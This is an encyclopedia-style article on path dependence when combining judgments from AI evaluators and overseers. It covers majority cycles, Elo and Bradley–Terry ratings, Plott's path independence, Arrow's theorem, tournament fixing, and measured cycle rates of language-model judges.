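# Path dependence in combining the judgments of many AI evaluators and overseers

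## When the order of combining judgments changes the result

Combining judgments is path dependent when the same judges, looking at the same material, can reach a different joint result if the steps are ordered or grouped differently. This matters for AI because developers train, rank and approve AI systems using combined judgments, such as ratings from people, grades from other AI models, and decisions from reviewers at successive checks.

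The order of combining judgments can change the result with only three judges and three answers. Suppose a chatbot has written answers a, b and c to the same question. From best to worst, judge 1 ranks them a, b, c, judge 2 ranks them b, c, a, and judge 3 ranks them c, a, b. The judges vote on two of the answers, then vote between the winner and the remaining answer.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
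|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a (judges 1 and 3) | a against c | c (judges 2 and 3) |
| b against c | b (judges 1 and 2) | b against a | a (judges 1 and 3) |
| c against a | c (judges 2 and 3) | c against b | b (judges 1 and 2) |

Whichever answer enters last wins, even though the judges' rankings are the same in every row and each ranking is consistent. This happens because two of the three judges prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, a pattern called a majority cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the example to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It became a founding problem of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective decisions.

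Committees often vote this way, and Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, works out the consequences. An option that beats every other option in a straight vote wins under any order, because no rival can eliminate it. Without such an option, entering late helps, because a latecomer has fewer rivals to defeat. In a three-way cycle, neither of the first two options can win. With *m* options, the committee takes only *m* − 1 votes, although there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so it can miss the vote that would reveal the problem. In the three-judge case, the missing vote is between the final winner and the answer eliminated in the first round, which would have won it.

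How often majority cycles occur depends on how much the judges have in common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, in a probability model with three or more people judging *n* options, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The chance therefore quickly approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real judges share standards that such a model may leave out, so the theorem does not estimate how often they produce cycles. But it is a reason to check for cycles when a language model can generate hundreds of candidate answers to one question.

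### Evaluators and ways of combining them

An evaluator is any source of judgments about an AI output, whether a person, a language model or a scoring model. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many judgments into one verdict, score or ranking. The simplest is majority rule on a single yes-or-no question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as a sum where each yes counts as +1, each no counts as −1, and the sign of the total gives the result. A sum is the same in any order, so majority rule cannot produce path dependence when independent evaluators each answer one such question once. Path dependence requires something more, such as a third option, a second question, a layer of subgroups, or an evaluator who knows another's judgment.

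Language models now do much of the evaluating. A judge model grades another model's output, typically against written criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026). A developer with ten thousand chatbot answers to grade can have a model do it overnight.

Many evaluators, human or not, give their judgments as pairwise comparisons: they see two outputs and pick the better one. On the public website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for one of the replies. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives every option *i* a strength *sᵢ* and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths:

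$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two options of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the stronger option a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points 88 percent. The analyst picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write this as minimising a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + e^(−(s_winner − s_loser))). Here too the order of the terms makes no difference, provided the analyst fits all the votes together. Applied to the three judges above, the fit returns a three-way tie, because each answer wins three of its six comparisons. The result no longer depends on order, but it leaves the choice open and predicts even chances for pairs on which the judges split two to one.

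The same formula underlies most reward models, which developers train on human or AI preferences to score outputs and then use to train another model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a neural network whose scores match those choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. If the people disagree, the fitting step has to reconcile their choices, so it acts as an aggregation rule even if no one thinks of it as one.

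A panel is a group of evaluators that judge the same output. For example, a developer might ask several language models whether an answer contains an error and go with the majority. Individual mistakes cancel out only to the extent that the panel's members err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines panels of commercial language models whose errors are correlated.

In a pipeline, the output of one stage determines what the next stage receives or does. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) gives the example of grant review, where an AI judge screens the proposals and the human panel reviews only those that pass.

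### What can be reordered or regrouped

A path is the order and grouping of options, questions, evaluators or training stages. The three-judge vote varies the order of the options. Options can also be split into groups, with the winners of each group compared in a final round. A method meets the economist Charles Plott's condition of path independence if this always gives the same result as choosing once from the whole set.

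The order of questions can also change the result, because when a panel decides several logically connected questions, its earlier answers can settle later ones. Something similar happens when a model revises its own text. Constitutional AI is a training method built on a written list of principles. As Conitzer and colleagues describe, the model rewrites its latest answer to fit one sampled principle, then rewrites the result to fit another, and the developers keep the last version. Rewriting for brevity and then for completeness may produce a different text from rewriting in the opposite order.

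Evaluators can speak one after another or vote in subgroups. Miller gives an example with fifteen voters in five districts of three. One party gets nine votes but loses the election, because it wins two districts unanimously and loses the other three by two votes to one. A developer who divides fifteen raters into five teams of three and counts each team's majority as one vote could likewise get a result that most of the raters voted against.

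Training stages, finally, come in an order whenever a developer trains a model on one kind of feedback and afterwards on another.

### Three sources of path dependence

Path dependence can come from the aggregation rule, from the judges or from the model in training.

In the rule-driven kind, the individual judgments stay fixed and the rule alone makes their order matter. The vote on a, b and c is one example. Another is the Elo rating system from chess, which Arena used for its rankings from its launch until it moved to Bradley–Terry, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game by comparing the result with the prediction. Suppose two AI models start at 1,000 points, no adjustment can exceed 32 points, and each model wins one of two comparisons. The model that wins first rises to 1,016 and becomes the slight favourite, so it drops about 17.5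 points when it loses the second comparison. It finishes at 998.5 and its opponent at 1,001.5. Swapping the order of the two comparisons reverses the ranking, even though each model still has one win.

Path dependence is judge-driven when evaluators see earlier items or judgments and this changes what they say. Li and Ding gave three language models the same thirty research proposals in 200 batches, shuffling the order each time, and had them accept or reject each proposal in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95 percent interval 3.9 to 8.9). Even a judge with no memory would show some gap, because fewer good proposals remain once a good one has been accepted, but with thirty proposals this can explain at most about 3.5 points. The effect also appears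 for all three judges in a statistical model that gives each proposal its own quality.

Learner-driven path dependence arises because each round of feedback changes the model that receives the next round. It can occur even when the combining rule doesn't depend on order and the judges aren't swayed by earlier judgments. Imagine that each round of training moves a model's caution halfway from its current level to the level that the round rewards. Starting from zero, a round that rewards full caution (1) followed by a round that rewards none (0) leaves the model at 0.25. The opposite order leaves it at 0.5. In real training, a more cautious model also writes different answers, so the evaluators in the second round judge texts that would not exist on the other path.

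When the combining rule causes the order dependence, an analyst can detect it from the recorded votes alone, by running them through the rule in other orders and checking whether the result changes. The remedy is a rule that gives the same result in any order. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a leaderboard for speech models, describes one that fits a Bradley–Terry model to the whole vote history at once.

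Replaying the recorded decisions in a different order would not reveal a problem with the judge that reviewed the grant proposals, because each decision already contains the influence of the one before it. The analyst has to have the judge review the proposals again in a new order. The carry-over can be addressed, for example, by showing the judge one proposal at a time in a fresh conversation, or by modeling it in a statistical correction. With a learner, collecting new judgments is not enough either. Someone has to return to the earlier version of the model and train it again along the other path, which can cost as much as the original training. A team that misidentifies the source of the order effect may therefore apply a sound remedy that doesn't help. For example, fitting all the votes jointly makes the calculation independent of their order, but if voters saw one another's votes, that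 influence is still in the data.

### Noise, bias and the choice of rule

Language models can give different answers to an identical request, so a verdict that changes between single runs in two orders is weak evidence of path dependence. The comparison needs a baseline. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeat a run with nothing changed, measure the share of verdicts that differ, and count only the excess over that share as evidence of influence. Li and Ding found that all three of their judges were stricter across some whole batches than others, so two batches run in different orders could differ for that reason alone. Consistent verdicts under one order also don't rule out path dependence, because the judge may still decide differently under another.

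Ordinary bias is a different fault from path dependence. A judge that favours long answers will favour them in every order, so reshuffling will not reveal the bias. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reviews research showing that the errors of AI judges are largely systematic. A panel whose members share an error will agree on it in whatever order their judgments are combined. Li and Ding distinguish validity, whether the judge applies the right standard, from measurement, whether the procedure recovers what the judge concluded. Path dependence is mostly a measurement problem, so removing it does not correct a wrong standard. The two faults overlap in the familiar case of a judge that favours whichever answer appears first, because this bias makes its verdict depend on the order.

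Aggregation rules can disagree without any path dependence. Conitzer and colleagues construct a set of 23 rankings of options A, B and C for which three rules pick different winners. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority from a cycle, elects B. None of these rules requires anyone to choose an order. However, the rankings contain a majority cycle, so a committee that voted on the options two at a time could elect any of the three, depending on the order of the votes.

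### Arbitrary results and the power to set the order

If a result depends on the path and nobody had a reason for choosing that path, the result rests partly on an accident, such as the order in which votes reached a server or in which a programmer listed the options. Such accidents are easy to overlook in AI development because, as An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, many machine-learning systems already carry out social choice, often implicitly and without anyone examining the values built into it. Training can also enlarge a small accident. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how hard the training pushes. With β at 10, if the order of the feedback alone creates a reward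 difference of half a point between two answers, their relative odds change by a factor of about 150.

Anyone who sets the voting order for the three judges and knows their rankings can pick the winner without altering a vote or persuading anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about rules that decide connected questions in a fixed sequence, calling them path-dependent and open to agenda manipulation. The power to pick the winner disappears if one option beats all the others, and under the two-at-a-time procedure it never extends to an option outside the leading cycle. Its use is hard to detect because the record shows only fair majority votes.

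Order can reasonably affect the result in some cases, however. A reviewer who has read the results of a security test knows more than one who wrote before the test, so letting the later verdict prevail makes use of that knowledge. Elo's greater weight on recent games has a similar justification in chess, where players improve and decline. The change to Bradley–Terry rested on the assumption that an AI model's performance stays fixed, but Arena warned in the same announcement that companies may alter their hosted models without notice. If they do, the older votes describe a model that visitors can no longer use. Anyone defending an order effect in this way has to identify something that the order tracks, such as better information or a real change in what is being judged. The order effect in the three judges' vote has no such justification, because entering last does not make answer c any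 better.

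## Choosing among options in stages

A developer with two hundred candidate answers can split them into batches, keep the winners of each batch and compare those winners in a final round. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, set out the condition under which the batching makes no difference. It applies to a choice function *C*, which takes any set of available options and returns the ones it selects, at least one and possibly several. The function is path-independent if, for all sets *A* and *B*,

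$$C(A \cup B) = C(C(A) \cup C(B))$$

The left side of the equation is the result of choosing from all the options at once, and the right side is the result of choosing from *A* and *B* separately, pooling the winners and choosing again. Applying the equation repeatedly extends it to any number of batches and rounds. *Rationalizing Path-Independent Choice Rules* (Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent form, *C*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *C*(*C*(*A*) ∪ *B*), in which new options are added to those chosen in an earlier round.

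A rule that keeps the two highest-scoring answers passes the test. Suppose batch *A* has answers with scores 9, 4 and 3, and batch *B* has answers with scores 8, 7 and 2. The rule keeps {9, 4} from *A* and {8, 7} from *B*. Applied again to those four, it keeps {9, 8}, the same pair it picks from all six. This works for any batches, because an answer in the top two overall is also in the top two of its own batch.

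A rule that keeps every answer scoring at least the average of its group can give different results depending on how the answers are grouped. If four answers score 10, 8, 3 and 1, their average is 5.5, and the rule keeps 10 and 8. If the same answers are first split into {10, 8} and {3, 1}, the group averages are 9 and 2, so 10 and 3 go forward. The average of those two is 6.5, so only 10 survives. The result changes even though no judges disagree and no score changes, because the rule compares each answer with the others in its group.

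The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival that a judge ranks below it, has the same weakness. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, give an example with seven judges. Two rank the options x, y, z, two rank them z, x, y, and three rank them y, z, x. When the judges choose from all three options, y wins with 8 points to 7 for z and 6 for x. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so x beats y by 4 to 3, y beats z by 5 to 2, and z beats x by 5 to 2. These results form a majority cycle, so whichever option enters last wins a staged vote.

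The Borda count's result can also depend on grouping when there is no majority cycle. Suppose three judges rank three answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. If all three answers are scored together, b wins with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c. But a beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins whenever the answers are compared two at a time, in any order. A developer who tried only the two-at-a-time orders would see the same winner each time and might wrongly conclude that grouping has no effect.

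### Two conditions that add up to path independence

In 1981 Aizerman and Malishevski broke path independence into two simpler requirements, which Yokote and colleagues state for any sets *X*′ ⊆ *X*:

- Contraction: an option that wins from a set also wins from any smaller set that contains it. In symbols, *C*(*X*) ∩ *X*′ ⊆ *C*(*X*′).
- Irrelevance of rejected options: removing losers leaves the choice unchanged. In symbols, if *C*(*X*) ⊆ *X*′, then *C*(*X*′) = *C*(*X*).

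A choice function is path-independent exactly when it satisfies both requirements. They are sufficient because, by contraction, any option that wins from *A* ∪ *B* also wins from whichever batch contains it. The first round therefore removes only options that would have lost anyway, and by the second requirement, removing them doesn't change the result.

The converse follows from the second form of Plott's equation. If *X*′ contains all the winners of *X*, then *C*(*X*) = *C*(*C*(*X*) ∪ *X*′) = *C*(*X*′), which is the irrelevance of rejected options. Contraction follows from splitting *X* into *X*′ and the rest. Choosing first from *X*′, and then from its winners together with the rest, must give the same result as choosing from *X* directly, so a winner of *X* that lies in *X*′ must have survived the first round.

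Two examples in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) show that a rule can satisfy either requirement and fail the other. One is a rule that follows the majority between any two options and returns all three when they form a cycle. It satisfies the second requirement trivially, because no option in the full set loses. It fails contraction because each option is chosen from the set of three but loses to one of the others when only those two are compared.

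The other example has six judges. Three rank the options a, c, b, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, b, a. A majority prefers a to c, another prefers c to b, and the judges split evenly between a and b. The rule keeps every option that no available rival beats. From the full set it keeps only a, since a beats c and c beats b. If the rule first compares a with c, it eliminates c, then keeps both a and b because they tie. Removing c early changes the result because c is the only option that beats b.

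These requirements make path independence easier to audit. An auditor who has the judges' rankings can rerun the rule after deleting a losing option, or on a shortlist that includes the winner. If the winner changes, some way of batching the options would also change the result.

The requirements are much stricter for a rule that always returns exactly one winner. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a when the rule compares two options at a time. Whichever option the rule picks from all three loses to one of the others in a pairwise comparison, which contraction forbids. So no three options can form a cycle. Since every pair also has a winner, the pairwise results form a single ranking from best to worst, and by contraction the rule must always pick the highest-ranked option available. A panel that wants one winner every time, regardless of batching, therefore needs a way to turn its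 members' rankings into one collective ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 which procedures can produce such a ranking. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents his answer as a conflict between five conditions:

- The procedure handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
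- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective comparison of x and y depends only on how individuals compare x and y.

With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. The last, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious, but a variant of the Borda count shows what it excludes. Suppose the seven judges compute Borda scores once, from all three options, and use the resulting ranking y, z, x for every later choice. Because this procedure always follows one ranking, it is path-independent and so satisfies contraction. But if the three judges who ranked the options y, z, x now move z to the bottom, the scores become 9 for x, 8 for y and 4 for z. The collective ranking now puts x above y although no judge changed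 their mind about x and y, which violates independence. As Kretz and Puppe explain, recomputing the scores for each smaller set satisfies Arrow's independence but violates contraction.

The standard proof uses the three-judge cycle with groups in place of single judges. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree. The whole panel is decisive, by the third condition. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split in two. Suppose the first part ranks the options a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b. Both parts prefer b to c, so the collective ranking puts b above c. If it also puts a above c, it sides with the first part against everyone else. Otherwise c is at least level with a, so b is above a, which only the second part prefers. By a further lemma, a group that can win one comparison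 against everyone else can win them all. One of the two parts is therefore decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive judge.

Arrow's procedures use only rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that using grades instead can avoid the problem. If every evaluator scores each output on a fixed scale, without regard to the other outputs, the average scores give a single ranking that stays the same however the outputs are batched, because the comparison between any two depends only on their own scores. But the developer has to assume that one evaluator's 7 means roughly what another's does, and that neither evaluator's scores change with the surrounding items.

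### What remains without a full collective ranking

Path independence alone is a weaker requirement than Arrow's, provided that the procedure may return several winners. It is enough for strict collective preference to be transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Ties need not be transitive. Arrow's proof then fails at the step where c ties with a, because ranking b above c no longer guarantees that b ranks above a, and non-dictatorial procedures become possible.

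These procedures are still very restricted. Gibbard (2014) proves in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that under Arrow's other conditions, every such procedure is a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament block a decision. A fixed group gets its way whenever its members agree, and the collective result is a tie whenever they differ. The group may be one person, who is then a dictator, or the whole panel, in which case every strict collective preference requires unanimity. Blair, Bordes and colleagues (1976) show in *Impossibility theorems without collective rationality* that at least one person still has a veto when choice is path-independent, even if it doesn't come from any underlying collective preference.

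Kretz and Puppe reach a similar result from a stronger independence condition, under which whether the panel keeps an option from a set may depend only on which judges would keep it from that set. If the judges and the panel must all choose path-independently, the panel keeps exactly the options that at least one member of the oligarchy would keep. Treating all judges equally puts everyone in the oligarchy, so the panel drops an option only if every judge rejects it. For the three judges in a cycle, the panel keeps all three answers. The rule can also discard compromises. If one judge ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the panel keeps a and c from the full set and drops b, because neither judge ranks it first.

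Even these rules fail if the panel must respond to changes of mind. Brandt and Harrenstein cite a 1972 theorem by Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein about collective choices determined by comparing options in pairs. If there are more than three people and one person's shift towards an option is enough to break a tie in its favour, someone must have a veto-like power over every pair. An oligarchy of several members avoids dictatorship only because it leaves such ties unbroken.

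A still weaker requirement is that strict collective preference contains no cycles. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that when options outnumber people, someone must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions, which depends on how many options and people there are. Options usually outnumber judges in AI evaluation, where a handful of judges may face hundreds of candidate outputs.

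Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes the problem to combining independence with what he calls fixity, the requirement that one collective preference settle every choice regardless of which options are available. He argues against fixity. A panel that picks one output from a single known list can drop fixity because it never has to choose from any other set. A developer who screens in batches or adds candidates later has to choose from several sets, so the theorems describe a real drawback for that developer.

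### Voting orders and knockout brackets

If one option beats every other by majority, a knockout bracket always picks it, as does a one-at-a-time vote. If no option does, both the shape of the contest and the order matter. Suppose judge 1 ranks four answers a, b, c, d, judge 2 ranks them b, c, d, a, and judge 3 ranks them c, d, a, b. By majority, a beats b, b beats c and d, c beats a and d, and d beats a.

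| Procedure | Contests | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time: c, d, b, a | c beats d, b beats c, a beats b | a |
| One at a time: a, c, d, b | c beats a, c beats d, b beats c | b |
| One at a time: b, a, d, c | a beats b, d beats a, c beats d | c |
| One at a time: c, b, a, d | b beats c, a beats b, d beats a | d |
| Bracket: a–b and c–d | a beats b, c beats d, c beats a | c |
| Bracket: a–c and b–d | c beats a, b beats d, b beats c | b |
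| Bracket: a–d and b–c | d beats a, b beats c, b beats d | b |

If the answers enter the vote one at a time, any of the four can win, including d, which every judge ranks below c. A knockout bracket rules out a and d, because the champion of a four-way bracket has to win two contests and each of them beats only one rival. In general, the champion of a bracket with *n* entrants has to win log₂ *n* contests, while the last answer to enter a one-at-a-time vote has to win only one.

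Anyone who knows the pairwise results can easily rig the one-at-a-time vote. They list the options their favourite beats, then the options that those beat, and so on, with each list forming a layer. If the layers eventually include every option, they can make the favourite win by entering the most distant layer first and the favourite last. Whichever option survives one layer loses to something in the next, so the lead moves towards the favourite one layer at a time. If the favourite is d, it beats a, a beats b, and b beats c, which gives the order c, b, a, d in the table.

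Rigging a bracket is harder. The tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some bracket makes a given player win when all pairwise results are known. Aziz and colleagues proved it NP-complete in 2014, according to *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods in the Complexity of Tournament Fixing* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Checking a proposed bracket is quick, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also yield fast methods for a great many other problems that currently have none. Sixteen players can be arranged in 638,512,875 different brackets. The best general algorithms avoid trying every bracket and take about 2*ⁿ* steps for *n* players, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly.

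The problem is easier in some special cases. If the results contain no cycles, the best player wins every bracket. If removing a few results would eliminate all cycles, known algorithms remain fast even for many players. Liu and colleagues prove the same when only a few players beat the favourite. But they also show that the problem stays hard even if ignoring a single result would take the favourite out of every cycle.

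This difficulty gives an AI evaluation little protection, because it concerns the worst case as the number of entrants grows, and for sixteen entrants 2*ⁿ* is only 65,536. An organiser can also learn the results in advance by running all 120 pairwise comparisons through the judge. Drawing the bracket at random does stop anyone from picking the winner, but the result still depends on the path. In the four-answer example, b has a two-thirds chance of winning and c has a one-third chance.

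### Drifting away by majority vote

So far the list of options has been fixed. If options can instead vary continuously, as when a text can be made slightly longer or more formal, a sequence of majority votes can end at almost any option. Suppose three judges assess a chatbot's style by two numbers, length and formality, and each prefers the version closer to their own ideal. Their ideals are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current style is (0.3, 0.3).

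Reflecting the current style across the line through two judges' ideals gives a style exactly as far from each of those ideals as the current one. A version slightly closer to the line is better for both judges, so it wins by two votes to one. Using the line through the first and second judges' ideals moves the style to about (0.3, −0.3). The line for the first and third judges then moves it to about (−0.3, −0.3), and the line for the second and third moves it to about (1.3, 1.3). Each further round of three votes adds nearly one to both numbers. After thirty votes the style is close to (10.3, 10.3), and all three judges prefer the original.

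Richard McKelvey proved the general result in 1976. He assumed a space of at least two dimensions, voters who prefer points closer to their own ideal, and majority votes between two points at a time. If every point loses to some other point, a finite sequence of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Norman Schofield extended the analysis to a broad class of smooth preferences in 1978, and their combined result is called the McKelvey–Schofield theorem.

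The drift cannot happen in one dimension. If an odd number of judges differ only on the ideal length, the middle judge's ideal beats every alternative. In two or more dimensions, such a stable point requires an unusual balance, such as three judges' ideals lying on a straight line.

The theorem shows that these sequences exist, but someone still has to find and propose the steps. It also assumes that proposals can come from anywhere in the space and that the judges notice tiny improvements. A team that approves a series of small revisions by majority vote can guard against the drift by occasionally comparing the latest version with the original. In the example, all three judges would vote for the original in that comparison.

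### Rules that need no order

Several rules avoid the problem of order by considering all the options at once. They give different results for the four answers in the table above. The last column shows the effect of withdrawing d, which every judge ranks below c.

| Rule | Result from a, b, c, d | Result without d |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c and d | a, b and c |
| Minimal covering set | a, b and c | a, b and c |
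| Borda count | c | a, b and c tie |
| Baldwin's rule | a, b and c tie | a, b and c tie |
| Nanson's rule | b | a, b and c tie |
| Maximal lottery | a, b or c, with equal chances | a, b or c, with equal chances |

The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. It can be large, and here it includes d. Brandt and Harrenstein discuss narrower alternatives, including the minimal covering set, which excludes d. Both rules satisfy the irrelevance of rejected options, so deleting a loser never changes the result. Neither satisfies contraction, since an option that survives from a cycle of three can lose when only two remain. Their larger drawback is that they can leave several options. A developer who has to release one answer must still choose among them, and a fixed tie-break, such as taking the first answer in the list, makes the result depend again on how someone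 happened to order the list.

The Borda count is more decisive. In the four-answer example, c gets 6 points, b 5, a 4 and d 3. Adding up each option's majority margins gives the same ranking, where a margin is the number of judges who prefer the option to a rival minus the number who prefer the rival. Goto and Nakada (2026) emphasise in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that these scores are additive. So if two separate panels both rank one option above another, the combined panel does too, and the order in which their scores arrive doesn't matter.

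But the Borda count depends heavily on which options are on the list. Without d, the other three options tie. Adding d, a worse version of c, gives c an extra point from every judge, while a and b gain fewer points. Someone who wants c to win could therefore submit inferior copies of it. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that every rule that assigns points by rank can violate the irrelevance of rejected options. The Borda count can also pass over an option that beats every rival, as it did with the earlier panel of five judges.

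Baldwin's and Nanson's rules fix that last fault by applying the Borda count in rounds. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest score and recalculates. Nanson's removes every option that does not score above the average. An option that beats every rival has only positive majority margins, so its score is always above average and neither rule can eliminate it. However, Goto and Nakada show that no rule of this kind keeps the Borda count's full consistency when panels merge. Each rule fixes its schedule of eliminations in advance, so no one can adjust it after seeing the votes, but the choice of schedule can still change the result. Baldwin's rule removes only d and ends in a tie, while Nanson's removes both a and d, after which b beats c.

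A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the majority margins. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it further in 1984. Write *m*(*x*, *y*) for the majority margin of *x* over *y*. A lottery that gives each option *x* the probability *p*(*x*) is maximal if, for every option *y*,

$$\sum_x p(x)\, m(x,y) \ge 0$$

In other words, no option would, on average, win a majority vote against the lottery's pick. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. An option that beats every other gets probability 1, so the pick is random only when no option does. For the seven judges in the Borda example, the probabilities are 3/7 for x, 3/7 for y and 1/7 for z. Option z has the lowest probability because it loses to y by a wide margin, and the option it beats, x, beats y only narrowly.

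Under the lottery, adding an inferior copy of c does not help c, and removing an option with no chance of winning does not change the other options' chances. But two runs of the same evaluation can produce different winners from identical judgments. An organiser could also repeat the draw until a preferred option wins, unless the procedure commits to the random seed in advance. Running the lottery in batches can also change each option's chance of winning. When the three judges' rankings produce a cycle, each answer has a one-third chance if the draw covers all three, but if the first round includes only a and b, a is certain to win it and then certain to lose to c.

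## Turning AI pairwise comparisons into winners and rankings

Even a single AI judge that compares two answers at a time can produce a cycle, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Any procedure that turns these verdicts into a winner or a ranking must contradict at least one of them, and the order of the comparisons often determines which one.

### How often AI judges give cyclic verdicts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers to the same instructions. They had the judge compare three chatbots' answers in pairs and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts formed a cycle. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

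| Chatbots compared | Cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| First well ahead of second, second well ahead of third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First well ahead, second and third close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First and second close, third well behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate. Swapping the positions of the two answers in a pair changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96 percent of the instructions.

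GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its verdict, so position bias is not the only cause. Averaging over both positions gave 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than picking one position at random. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

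Both judges are now several generations old. A judge's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many cycles to expect from a newer one. Suppose three options have a true order, and the judge picks the better of any two with probability *q*, making its errors independently. A cycle arises if it gets only the comparison of the best and worst options wrong, or only that one right, so the probability of a cycle is

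$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2 q = q(1-q)$$

If errors are independent, a cycle rate of 4 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 96 percent. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites much lower accuracy on a harder task, predicting which of two machine-learning programs will perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent. Under the same assumption, either model would produce cycles about 24 percent of the time. But real errors often follow a pattern. A judge that always prefers the longer program may be wrong half the time without ever producing a cycle, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of accuracy.

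Reported rates also depend on what researchers count as a cycle. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96 percent for the model Qwen2.5-Max, but this figure is not comparable with those in the table. It is the share of answers that belong to any inconsistent group, and it treats a pair as tied if swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. If a judge rates a and b as tied, and b and c as tied, but prefers a to c, the measure counts all three answers as inconsistent, even though this pattern is normal for a judge that notices only large differences.

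Yu and colleagues also tried to train a more consistent judge by removing the roughly 20 percent of training comparisons that conflicted with a consistent ranking of the answers. Their measure of inconsistency fell from 64.28 to 50.50 percent, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Ranking against a fixed baseline

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often they beat a single baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. This takes fewer comparisons than pairing every chatbot with every other. If each chatbot's chance of winning depended only on its own strength score and its opponent's, as in the Bradley–Terry model, any baseline would give the same ranking, because a stronger chatbot would win more often against every baseline.

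The choice of baseline matters when that assumption fails. Suppose a judge ranks chatbots a, b and c in the order a, b, c on one instruction; b, c, a on another; and c, a, b on a third.

| Baseline | Win rates of the other two | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a | c 67%, b 33% | c, a, b |
| b | a 67%, c 33% | a, b, c |
| c | b 67%, a 33% | b, c, a |

Each chatbot comes first under one baseline, even though the judge is perfectly consistent on every instruction. This happens because the judge ranks the chatbots differently on different instructions, much as different voters rank candidates differently. A ranking that changes with the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent, although Xu and colleagues attribute the changes they found to cycles on individual instructions.

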